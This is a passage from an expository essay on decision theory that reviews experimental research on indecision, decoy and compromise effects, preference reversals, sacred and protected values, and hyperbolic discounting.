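So forcing people to answer usually does little harm to the decisions, but it can occasionally do a lot.

Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The error was 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided cases and 0.16 with forced answers, even when those answers contained only the kind of noise the algorithm expected. An "undecided" answer is useful because it shows that the two options are nearly balanced, whereas a choice shows only which one the person favours. Whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided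 most of the time.

Real people may be less helpful than the simulated ones, who reported their indecision according to a model whose form the algorithm already knew. The tasks were also much simpler than judging a language model's responses. Flanigan and Si measure every loss against a weighted sum of the person's priorities, though they don't claim that this sum is what she most prefers. That standard is sensible for someone who has definite weights and just finds them hard to apply. But someone like the job-seeker with two utility functions has no single set of weights to discover. A developer who estimates one from her forced answers has made the trade-off for her, even if the estimate accurately predicts her next choice.

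## How the menu and the question change the choice

Someone with no definite weights for her priorities can choose by comparing the available options with each other. Her choice may then change when a third option becomes available, even one she would never take. It may also change when an experimenter asks her to price the options or reject one, rather than pick one. None of this should happen if she has a single utility function, because each option's score then doesn't depend on the other options or the wording of the question.

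### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products that differed on two attributes. One choice was between a $1.80 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 50 and a $2.60 six-pack rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a $1.80 six-pack rated 40. The beer rated 50 is clearly better than this decoy, but the beer rated 70 isn't, because it costs more.

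Students almost never chose a decoy, but adding one made them more likely to choose the option that beat it. This attraction effect raised one car's share from 44% to 66% and averaged about 9 percentage points across all the products. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed with 372 students that a decoy could help either of two beers.

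| Third beer on the menu | Chose $1.90, quality 65 | Chose $2.80, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% |
| $2.20, quality 65 | 43% | 55% |
| $3.10, quality 75 | 19% | 77% |

Both decoys led to violations of regularity, the rule that adding an option can't increase the share of choices going to an existing option. This is a weak requirement, because a group of people with different rankings satisfies it, and so does one person whose ranking changes from day to day. Anyone who ranks the $1.90 beer first out of three still ranks it first when one of the others is removed.

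Simonson also found a compromise effect, in which an option gains when it becomes the middle one. He used four televisions:

- $503, picture quality 100
- $350, picture quality 85
- $299, picture quality 80
- $146, picture quality 65

When the menu consisted of the first three sets, 51% of students chose the $350 set and 23% chose the $299 set. When it consisted of the last three, 43% chose the $350 set and 48% chose the $299 set. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise option.

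The television figures don't necessarily violate regularity. If students had seen only the middle two sets and split 51 to 49, neither share would have risen when a third set was added. But the figures do conflict with the common assumption that people have diminishing returns to both money and quality. Each extra point of quality costs $10.20, so the four sets lie on a straight line. Under that assumption, each person has a favourite point on the line and likes sets less the further they are from it in either direction. Anyone who likes the $503 set best then prefers the $350 set to the $299 set, so the $503 set can take buyers only from the $350 one. The first menu therefore implies that 23% of students prefer the $299 set to the $350 set. By the same reasoning, the second menu implies that 57% do.

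The simplest noisy utility model can't explain this result either. In that model, a new option takes buyers from the others in proportion to their existing shares, so the ratio between those shares stays the same. Here, buyers preferred the $350 set to the $299 set by more than two to one before the new option was added, but slightly preferred the $299 set afterwards.

In another test, the extra option wasn't available. Students could choose a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, or one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. When they also read about an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When they instead read about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did. A utility maximiser could respond this way if she learned something about batteries in general from the unavailable one. Simonson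 tried to prevent such learning by telling everyone the range of each attribute across the whole market.

### Numbers and pictures

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that the attraction effect may be limited to products described entirely in numbers. They found no attraction effect in any of 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape version. If the attraction effect had applied, adding the weaker drink would have led more people to choose normal grape. Instead, the share who chose it fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

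Their most informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. In an experiment with televisions, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was shown as a number, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when picture quality was shown in a photograph. In a larger version with about 4,000 people, the decoy again raised the target's share only with numbers, but it did not lower it with photographs.

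Perhaps a decoy works only when people notice that one option beats it. People can easily see that two gambles have the same chance of winning when both are labelled 28%, but they can't be sure when the chances are shown as shaded wheels. This explains only some of the results. When people rated the televisions' pictures before choosing, a small attraction effect appeared (34% to 41%), but estimating the chances on the wheels before choosing made no difference.

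More recent papers also describe mixed evidence. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that context effects occur in many settings but can disappear or reverse. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) found the effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied a lot between people.

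The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the third option reliably changed one option's share relative to the other's. But the attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced absolute shares, which are the shares that regularity constrains. According to an earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, decoys cause violations of regularity only when they favour the higher-quality brand.

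A change in relative shares is still odd, even when regularity holds. Suppose a decoy takes 5% of buyers, all from the competitor, while the target keeps its 50%. Anyone who prefers the decoy to the competitor should like the target even more, and so should have chosen the target before the decoy was added. There is therefore good evidence that menus affect choices between numerical descriptions, but the evidence that no mixture of rankings could explain the choices is weaker than the attraction effect's fame might lead readers to expect.

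### Choosing, pricing and rejecting

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people may choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Suppose a safe bet offers an 80% chance of $10 and a long shot offers a 20% chance of $40. A person might choose the safe bet but value it at $7 and the long shot at $9. But if those prices are correct and they prefer $9 to $7, transitivity requires them to prefer the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to explain the result away, but found it again. Many psychologists have since concluded that people construct a preference in response to each question rather than report a stable one they already have.

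*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern if people make errors. Suppose a lottery is worth $12 to someone, so she prefers a certain $14. If her stated prices vary with a standard deviation of $4, she will price the lottery below $14 about 69% of the time. If her errors are twice as large when she chooses between the two, she will choose the $14 only 60% of the time. Her preference is the same in both tasks, but researchers have usually treated a gap like this as inconsistency.

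If errors and tastes are both symmetric and unrelated to each other, stable preferences imply only that the percentage of people favouring the safer option when choosing is on the same side of 50% as the percentage favouring it when pricing. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when pricing, which is the usual finding. But in only 20% were the two percentages on opposite sides of 50% by more than chance could easily explain. The same was true of 12% of 424 newer experiments.

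This is weak support for stable preferences, because the test can miss large inconsistencies. The newer experiments recorded both a choice and a price from each person, which allowed a stronger test. Assuming that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that average preferences differed between choosing and pricing in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The differences had no overall direction. People tended to be more cautious when choosing if the alternative to a sure sum was a lottery with two possible outcomes, but more cautious when pricing if the lottery had three. The distribution of stated prices wasn't symmetric, so some of these differences may come from assuming normality. The question probably affects the answer, but not by making people generally more cautious when choosing.

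People's choices can also depend on whether they are asked which option to choose or which to reject. In 1993, Eldar Shafir described two divorcing parents in a custody case. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked who should get custody, 64% of people said Parent B. When he asked another group who should be denied it, 55% also said Parent B. If preferences were stable, the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%.

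Shafir, Simonson and Tversky explained this in the same year with a theory of reason-based choice. When people can't easily weigh up the options, they look for reasons. They look for good qualities when deciding whom to choose and bad ones when deciding whom to reject, and Parent B has more of both. The theory also explains the menu effects. Being better than a decoy is a reason to choose an option no matter how people weigh price against quality, and a middle option is easy to defend to people who care about either.

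Simonson had tested this idea by telling some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. This strengthened the attraction effect, as he had predicted. It barely affected the compromise effect, although it had strengthened that effect in a pilot study.

The custody result has not replicated well. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, found a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. They found the original effect in two problems, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four. The theory is also hard to test because, as Simonson acknowledges, most choices have many possible justifications, and it is difficult to predict which ones people will find convincing.

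### Elimination by aspects

Tversky proposed a more exact account in 1972. In his model, elimination by aspects, a person thinks of one desirable feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it, until only one option is left. Important features are more likely to come to mind first, but the order isn't fixed as it is in a lexicographic semiorder, so the same person may choose differently the next time.

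Suppose the job-seeker is equally likely to think first of good pay, which only job A has, or plenty of free time, which only job B has. She then chooses each job half the time. Now suppose she is also offered a job almost identical to A, but in another building. She still takes B if she thinks of free time first, but if she thinks of pay first, she eliminates B and chooses between the two similar jobs. So she chooses B 50% of the time and each of the similar jobs about 25% of the time. The proportional model would give each job a one-third chance, which seems wrong, since adding a job similar to A shouldn't make free time less attractive.

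But the model can't explain the attraction effect. The target has every desirable feature that its decoy has, so whenever the decoy survives a round, the target does too, and the decoy eventually loses to the target. Adding the decoy therefore doesn't change the target's chance of beating the competitor. As Huber and colleagues point out, the model always satisfies regularity.

### Decision field theory

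Decision field theory is a psychological model in which people build up a preference over time. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed it in 1993, and in 2001 they and Robert Roe extended it to choices among three or more options. At each moment a person attends to one attribute, compares the options on it, and adds each option's advantage or disadvantage to that option's running total. Her attention then moves, partly at random, and she keeps comparing until one total reaches a threshold.

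In a simplified version for two jobs, each moment spent thinking about pay moves the job-seeker one step towards A, and each moment thinking about time moves her one step towards B. She decides when she is three steps from the start in either direction. If she thinks of pay, time, pay, pay, time, pay and pay, she is 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and then 3 steps towards A, so she takes A after moving back towards B twice. She needs nine steps on average if she gives both attributes equal attention, and about four if she thinks about pay 90% of the time.

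If she thinks about pay 60% of the time, she chooses A about 77% of the time. In a hurry, she might decide after a single step and choose A only 60% of the time, while a threshold of six steps would raise the figure to 92%. A noisy utility function could produce the same percentage for any one of these thresholds. Decision field theory also accounts for how long people take to choose between two options and why haste makes their choices less predictable.

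With three options, the model also subtracts a fraction of each option's total from the totals of similar options. This inhibition produces the attraction effect. Suppose that on average each moment adds 0.25 to the target and the competitor and subtracts 0.5 from the decoy, which resembles only the target. After one moment, the target and competitor are both at 0.25. If inhibition then subtracts 10% of the decoy's total from the target's, the target gains 0.05, because the decoy's total is −0.5. After two moments, the target is therefore at 0.55 and the competitor at 0.50.

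Inhibition also produces the compromise effect. The middle option inhibits both extremes, but the extremes are too different to inhibit each other, so their totals tend to rise and fall together. When the middle option's total is low, both extremes have high totals and split the choices between them.

If this account is right, context effects should grow as people deliberate. Jonathan Pettibone found in 2012 that both the attraction and compromise effects were larger when people had more time, which is evidence against the idea that decoys work mainly by helping people settle a hard choice quickly. The mechanism is more disputed. Marius Usher and James McClelland objected in 2004 that a negative total is unlikely to boost its neighbours in a real brain, and proposed that people instead give disadvantages more weight than advantages.

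How much better decision field theory predicts choices depends on the menu. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp compared it in 2014 with two standard noisy utility models, using repeated choices between consumer products. In their first experiment, all the models predicted equally well. In the second, they used menus designed to distinguish between the models, and decision field theory did better. A noisy utility function may therefore be good enough for many ordinary menus. Decision field theory would also need a further assumption about how people perceive or compare attributes to explain why replacing a number with a picture should remove the attraction effect.

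### Choosing without a common scale

Decision field theory still combines all the attributes into one total for each option. Walasek and Brown (2023, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*) argue that people often can't do this because they have no common scale for their values. In their view, people compare options with respect to a "covering value", such as being a good teacher, and have no higher value that would let them trade one covering value off against another.

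A university hiring a lecturer might have to choose between one candidate with an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often others cite her research) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and another with an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The choice is easy if only research or only teaching matters, but if both do, Walasek and Brown think there is no answer to whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The committee can choose by one value alone, or count how many values favour each candidate. Either way, it needs to know only which candidate is better on each value, because the size of a difference is useful only if it can be compared with other differences on a common scale.

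Counting ranks can lead to cycles, as in their example of three apartments:

| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. This cycle is the same paradox that can arise when three voters rank three candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions and always avoid such problems. Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to the values of a single person.

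Voting between values can also produce the attraction effect. Walasek and Brown describe a model by Bergner, Oppenheimer and Detre in which a person forms several rankings based on different goals and combines them by a scoring rule. The job-seeker with two utility functions, 2·pay + time and pay + 2·time, can illustrate this. The first function ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A, so the vote is tied. If a decoy is added that has the same free time as A but pays 58 instead of 60, the first function ranks the jobs A, decoy, B, and the second ranks them B, A, decoy. If first place earns two points and second place one, A now wins with three points to B's two, although neither function has changed.

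Some of the evidence fits Walasek and Brown's view. They cite experiments by Deparis and colleagues in which people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When people were allowed to say they couldn't compare two apartments, they did so almost 20% of the time. Other researchers found that the amount people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available, which is surprising if people have a fixed exchange rate between money and pain.

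But Walasek and Brown overstate their case when they call inconsistency inevitable without a common scale. One of Arrow's conditions is that no single voter always gets their way, and a committee can break the equivalent condition for values by always putting one value first. If it always puts research first and considers teaching only to break ties, it never contradicts itself and never trades one value for the other. Context effects don't show that a common scale is missing either, since decision field theory produces them with a single total for each option.

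They also predict that context effects would disappear if an experimenter told people to choose a smartphone mainly by its battery life. A utility function that gave nearly all its weight to battery life would imply the same result, so this test couldn't distinguish between the two views.

Budget experiments provide a better test, because someone who uses only ranks has no reason to care about the exact exchange rate. Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave away more when giving was cheaper, and people judging the imaginary war saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Walasek and Brown could reply that people in these experiments had a single covering value, such as fairness or moral rightness, that let them make trade-offs. But if any successful trade-off counts as evidence of a covering value, the theory can't be proved wrong. To test it, researchers would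 have to identify people's covering values before seeing their choices. As a start, Walasek and Brown suggest using computer models of language to find the values behind the reasons people give.

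## Studies of trade-offs that people refuse to make

Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people find some trade-offs offensive, not just confusing. A hiring committee may not know how many citations make up for weaker teaching, but a parent who is asked what her child is worth in dollars is usually offended by the question.

A sacred value is a value its holder says may not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. It needn't be religious, and the examples in Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, include racial equality and individual freedom as well as faith in God. In a routine trade-off, such as buying a house, both sides are ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when someone sells a vote. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor can save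 only one of two patients. A utility function treats all three the same way, by giving each option a number.

### Blame for the hospital administrator

In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups whether people should be free to make various deals. Taboo deals, such as buying votes, body organs or adoption rights, caused much more outrage than routine ones, such as paying for food or a cleaner (4.48 against 2.68 on a seven-point scale). Libertarians barely minded the taboo deals, while Marxists also objected to many of the routine ones. So which trades people consider taboo depends a lot on their community.

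In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two equally sick boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time.

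| Average outrage at Robert | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Child against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Child against child | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were far angrier if Robert chose the money over Johnny (5.41) than if he saved Johnny (2.45). Saving Johnny didn't fully protect Robert from blame if he decided slowly, when outrage was about 3.4, compared with 1.51 if he decided quickly.

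Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that "to compare is to destroy", meaning that someone who puts a price on a friendship or a child has already failed as a friend or parent. A simpler explanation is that observers treat thinking time as evidence of what Robert values. Close choices usually take longer, so a long delay suggests that Robert found the salaries tempting. In the tragic version, a quick decision may suggest that he didn't take the other boy's life seriously.

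Participants then said how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that just thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people want to reaffirm the value at stake, a response they call moral cleansing. Willingness averaged 4.88 after the taboo version and 4.06 after the tragic one. It was highest (5.33) when Robert had thought about the taboo trade-off for a long time.

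Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the story might have convinced people that hospitals need more resources. But both versions mentioned a shortage of organ donors, and a slow decision increased willingness to help only in the taboo version. A bigger weakness is that participants only had to say they intended to help, not actually do it.

### Protected values and quantity

The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues study "protected values", which are much the same as sacred values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) propose that these values come from rules about what people may do, and not only from concern about consequences. If so, people should care more about whether someone breaks a rule than about how much damage results. In five studies, they found that people tended to care less about the amount of damage when it involved values they refused to trade. People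 also tended to feel a moral obligation about these values, to be angry at the idea of trading them, and to deny that any trade was necessary.

Lim and Baron found the same pattern in 1996 among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. They asked about 20 actions, such as logging untouched forests or exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5% of their answers, students said that the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. They agreed in only 36% of these cases that it would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% of cases where they opposed an action but would allow it for a large enough benefit. Students reported stronger feelings about their protected values, so the difference isn't because they cared less about them. Some may have disagreed that doubling the number was worse because they didn't want to suggest that a little of something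 forbidden was acceptable.

A rule about actions can conflict with the value it is meant to protect. In one of Baron's scenarios, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. Someone who put the survival of species above everything else would open the dam. But Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause such harm, even to prevent more of it.

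By contrast, Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values about the environment tended to prefer action and were more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses made no difference to people with strong protected values, though it strongly affected people with few. So a protected value can involve a rule to protect something as well as a rule not to harm it.

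### Peace deals with and without money

Most of these participants considered imaginary cases that had little to do with their own lives. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people directly involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

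Everyone opposed the compromises, but only some treated the issue as sacred. Among settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. About 80% of refugees took a similar position on their right to return to their former homes in Israel, and 54% of students did so on both that right and Jerusalem.

Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal in which Israel and a Palestinian state would exist side by side. One-third read about the compromise alone, one-third about the compromise with an added benefit, and one-third about the compromise with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table gives one deal for each group.

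| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
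| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

Settlers and students who didn't consider the issue sacred were less opposed to the deal when it came with an added benefit. Those who did, along with refugees with sacred values, were angrier and more supportive of violent opposition when the benefit was added. The benefit was money in some deals and a life of peace and prosperity in others.

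Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. Adding them to the compromise roughly halved the odds that a student would report intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three quarters. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they probably mattered because of what they expressed.

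These were survey answers, and someone angry about a deal might still vote for it. Each participant also saw only one version, so nobody ranked a deal with money below the same deal without it. This could matter because Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how they judged harmful decisions one at a time, whereas the total amount of harm affected their judgments when they compared two decisions.

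Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) reports that material offers can also backfire in Indonesia, India, Afghanistan and Iran. His own team did this research, so it provides less support than an independent replication would.

### Absolute priority and the continuity axiom

People can refuse a trade and still be able to rank the options. The settlers who would never give up land ranked keeping it above the deal. An agent can even give one value absolute priority over all others (lexical priority) and still have a complete and transitive ranking.

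Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, mention someone who says she would never trade life for money but would cross a street, and so risk being hit by a car, to collect $1,000. If life really had absolute priority for her, she would stay at home unless she was certain to cross safely. Such a priority would violate the continuity axiom, as would judging jobs by free time and looking at pay only to break ties. Her preferences could still satisfy independence, but describing them would take two numbers for each option, such as the chance of survival and the expected amount of money.

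Giving death a utility of minus infinity doesn't work as a substitute, because any gamble with some chance of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. A one-in-a-million risk of death would be as bad as certain death.

If someone really gave survival absolute priority over money, money would affect her choices only when her options gave her exactly the same chance of survival. This would rarely happen, because almost everything she did would slightly affect that chance.

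But refusing to sell something at any price doesn't necessarily mean that someone gives it absolute priority. Suppose losing a forest has a utility of −10, and the utility of money rises with the amount but never goes above 1. No payment can then make up for the certain loss of the forest. If the risk of losing it is p, however, a payment worth nearly 1 gives an expected utility of nearly

1 − 10p,

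which is positive when the risk is below 10%. This person has an ordinary utility function that satisfies continuity, even though she can truthfully say that no amount of money would persuade her to cut down the forest. To distinguish her from someone with an absolute priority, researchers have to ask about small risks.

An absolute priority also doesn't explain why money made the peace deals less acceptable. If someone ranks land first and money second, a payment should make the deal slightly more acceptable, because both versions give up the same land. The results make more sense if adding a payment turns a painful compromise into a sale. A utility function can represent this only if its outcomes include how people gave up the land as well as what they received.

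### Small risks to a protected value

Baron and Leshner tested small risks by asking 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its benefits ranged from higher profits for farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The researchers counted a value as protected if someone said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

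| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People often accepted small risks that they had said were unacceptable. But in 57% of cases involving a protected value, they didn't approve the genetically engineered wheat even when the risk was one in ten million. They may have given the protected value absolute priority, or they may have disliked genetic engineering.

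Baron and Leshner suggest that people may also have treated a very small probability as zero, so they ran another experiment that varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. It covered ten issues, such as the extinction of a species or the loss of a Native American language. People with protected values were more willing to allow a single instance of harm than 125 instances, and the number of instances affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that quantity matters less for protected values. Seeing a series of amounts together may have made people notice a difference that they ignored when asked about it in the abstract.

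Ignoring small risks can have the same result as the car buyer's ignoring of small costs. Suppose an official treats a risk of one in 100,000 as zero and approves 100,000 new crops, each of which has that chance of wiping out a species. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one extinction is about 63%. She might not have accepted that risk if she had considered all the crops in a single decision.

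### Rewording and counterexamples

People may also refuse a trade because they haven't thought of a good enough reason to accept it. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner first asked people whether each of eight actions could ever be acceptable. For four of the actions, they then asked some of the participants to imagine a benefit that would justify each one, regardless of their earlier answers. The share of these four that people considered unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48% to 34%, while the share barely changed for the other four. The instructions suggested that such benefits might exist, so some people may have changed their answers to be cooperative.

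Baron and Leshner let people qualify their refusals by choosing from a list, which included the option that an action would be acceptable if it saved a life. In about a third of cases, people still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. They rarely said that exceptions existed but people couldn't recognise them reliably (9%), so few of these refusals seem to be a deliberate policy of following a strict rule to avoid mistakes.

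Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, if Robert's hospital would use the $1 million to treat other dying patients, he could describe this as a choice between lives. People might find that easier to accept, even if the money went to the same salaries and equipment as before.

People seem fairly willing to make tragic trade-offs. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes. When both programmes involved protected values, people thought in 66% of cases that it would not be immoral to cut either one to spare the other. But they were more likely to say that such choices could always be avoided (23%) than when neither value was protected (12%). People also made orderly compromises between soldiers' and civilians' lives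 in the imaginary war, which is further evidence that they can weigh sacred values against each other.

For *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues had 75 students make 160 quick choices between moral values, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish. The students took about 2.5 seconds per choice on average, and slightly longer when they valued the two more equally, as we would expect if they were comparing how strongly they held each value. But the task didn't let them refuse to choose, and not everyone holds these values sacred.

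### Refusals during the war in Ukraine

People might give up a sacred value once they have to suffer the consequences of protecting it. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) provides some evidence about this from Ukraine, although the choices were still hypothetical. It surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, using a conjoint experiment, in which people compare options whose features the researchers vary independently. The options were strategies for self-defence, and the features included deaths, the risk of nuclear attack, and political and territorial concessions.

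People rejected concessions to Russia regardless of these costs. According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, 79% opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon repeated the experiment with 2,580 Ukrainians between December 2024 and January 2025, and added a version in which self-defense would cause greater harm. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026), they report that people still categorically rejected Russian control but had become less opposed to neutrality and to giving up territory.

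This change suggests that some refusals that look absolute can weaken after years of war. It doesn't prove that people had always been willing to give up territory for enough in return, because their values might have changed, or they might have become less confident that fighting would recover the territory. The continued rejection of Russian control doesn't prove an absolute priority either, because someone who expected a Russian-controlled government to kill or imprison many people could reject it by weighing the likely consequences.

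### Preference, rule or signal

If a refusal gives a value absolute priority, it should hold for any risk, however small, but many of the refusals in Baron and Leshner's experiments didn't. An ordinary utility function with a very large weight on the sacred value can explain why people accept small risks to that value. But a function that counts only material outcomes can't explain why money made a peace deal less acceptable, or why some people wouldn't sacrifice two species to save twenty.

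Rules explain these results better. A rule against selling land can make a payment objectionable, and a rule against destroying species can forbid destroying a few to save many. But a rule such as "never cause an extinction" doesn't specify whether taking a one-in-ten-million risk counts as causing one, so people can sincerely believe in the rule and still be unsure how to apply it. Their preferences over risky options may then be incomplete, even though they firmly reject a certain extinction.

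Refusal can also be a signal to others. Robert's slow decision made people think less of him even when he saved Johnny, so anyone in his position has a reason to refuse the money quickly and publicly. Atran likewise argues that sacred values signal group identity. But people don't seem to refuse only to send a signal. Baron and Spranca found the same pattern of answers when the experimenters couldn't tell which values people were answering about. Lim and Baron found that students were only slightly more likely to approve of exaggerating their opposition when a value was protected (50% compared with 43%), and for nearly half the actions the difference was reversed.

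Before they compromise, people may also want a signal that the other side acknowledges their sacred values. In 2006, a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, told Ginges and colleagues that Israel should apologise for "our tragedy in 1948", after which the two sides could negotiate over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could "deal" once Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men were willing to discuss a compromise on these terms, but they may also have been bargaining, since negotiators sometimes claim that a value is absolute to get better terms.

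## Laboratory and field studies of conflict between present and later wants

A smoker may say on Sunday that she wouldn't smoke another cigarette under any circumstances, then light one on Monday. Her options are the same and she has learned nothing new about smoking, but on Monday she can have the cigarette straight away.

### How a preference can reverse as time passes

Suppose a person values a delayed reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days:

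value = amount / (1 + delay).

A person might take 50 today over 80 tomorrow, but prefer to wait for the 80 if both rewards were ten days further off.

| When she compares them | 50, the sooner reward | 80, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 50/11 = 4.55 | 80/12 = 6.67 |
| On the day | 50/1 = 50 | 80/2 = 40 |

A person may plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it becomes available sooner. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, after the curve that a reward's value follows as the delay grows. If a one-day delay halves the value of an immediate reward, an extra day takes only about 8% off the value of a reward already ten days away.

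Exponential discounting never produces a reversal, because each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, the 80 is worth 72 on the day the 50 is available. Ten days earlier, the 80 is worth 25.1 and the 50 is worth 17.4, so the ratio between them is still 1.44. A more impatient discounter, with a factor of 0.6, would take the 50 because the 80 would be worth only 48, but she would have planned to take it all along.

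A hyperbolic discounter can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. At any one moment, her formula gives each dated reward a number, so her ranking is complete and transitive. If she ranks lotteries by the average of those numbers, she satisfies continuity and independence too. But she violates a further requirement, that her ranking of two dated rewards stay the same as the dates approach. This can cost her money, because she would pay a small fee today to swap 50 in ten days for 80 in eleven, and another on the tenth day to swap back.

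### Ainslie's bargaining among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on these reversals. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person as a population of competing interests that bargain with one another over time. Today's self wants the 50 but would like her later selves to wait for the 80, and each later self will feel the same. She can't give her later selves orders, but her choice today is evidence of how she will choose next time, which gives her a reason to wait.

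Suppose the same choice comes up every two days, and she looks five choices ahead. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth

50 + 16.7 + 10 + 7.1 + 5.6 = 89.4

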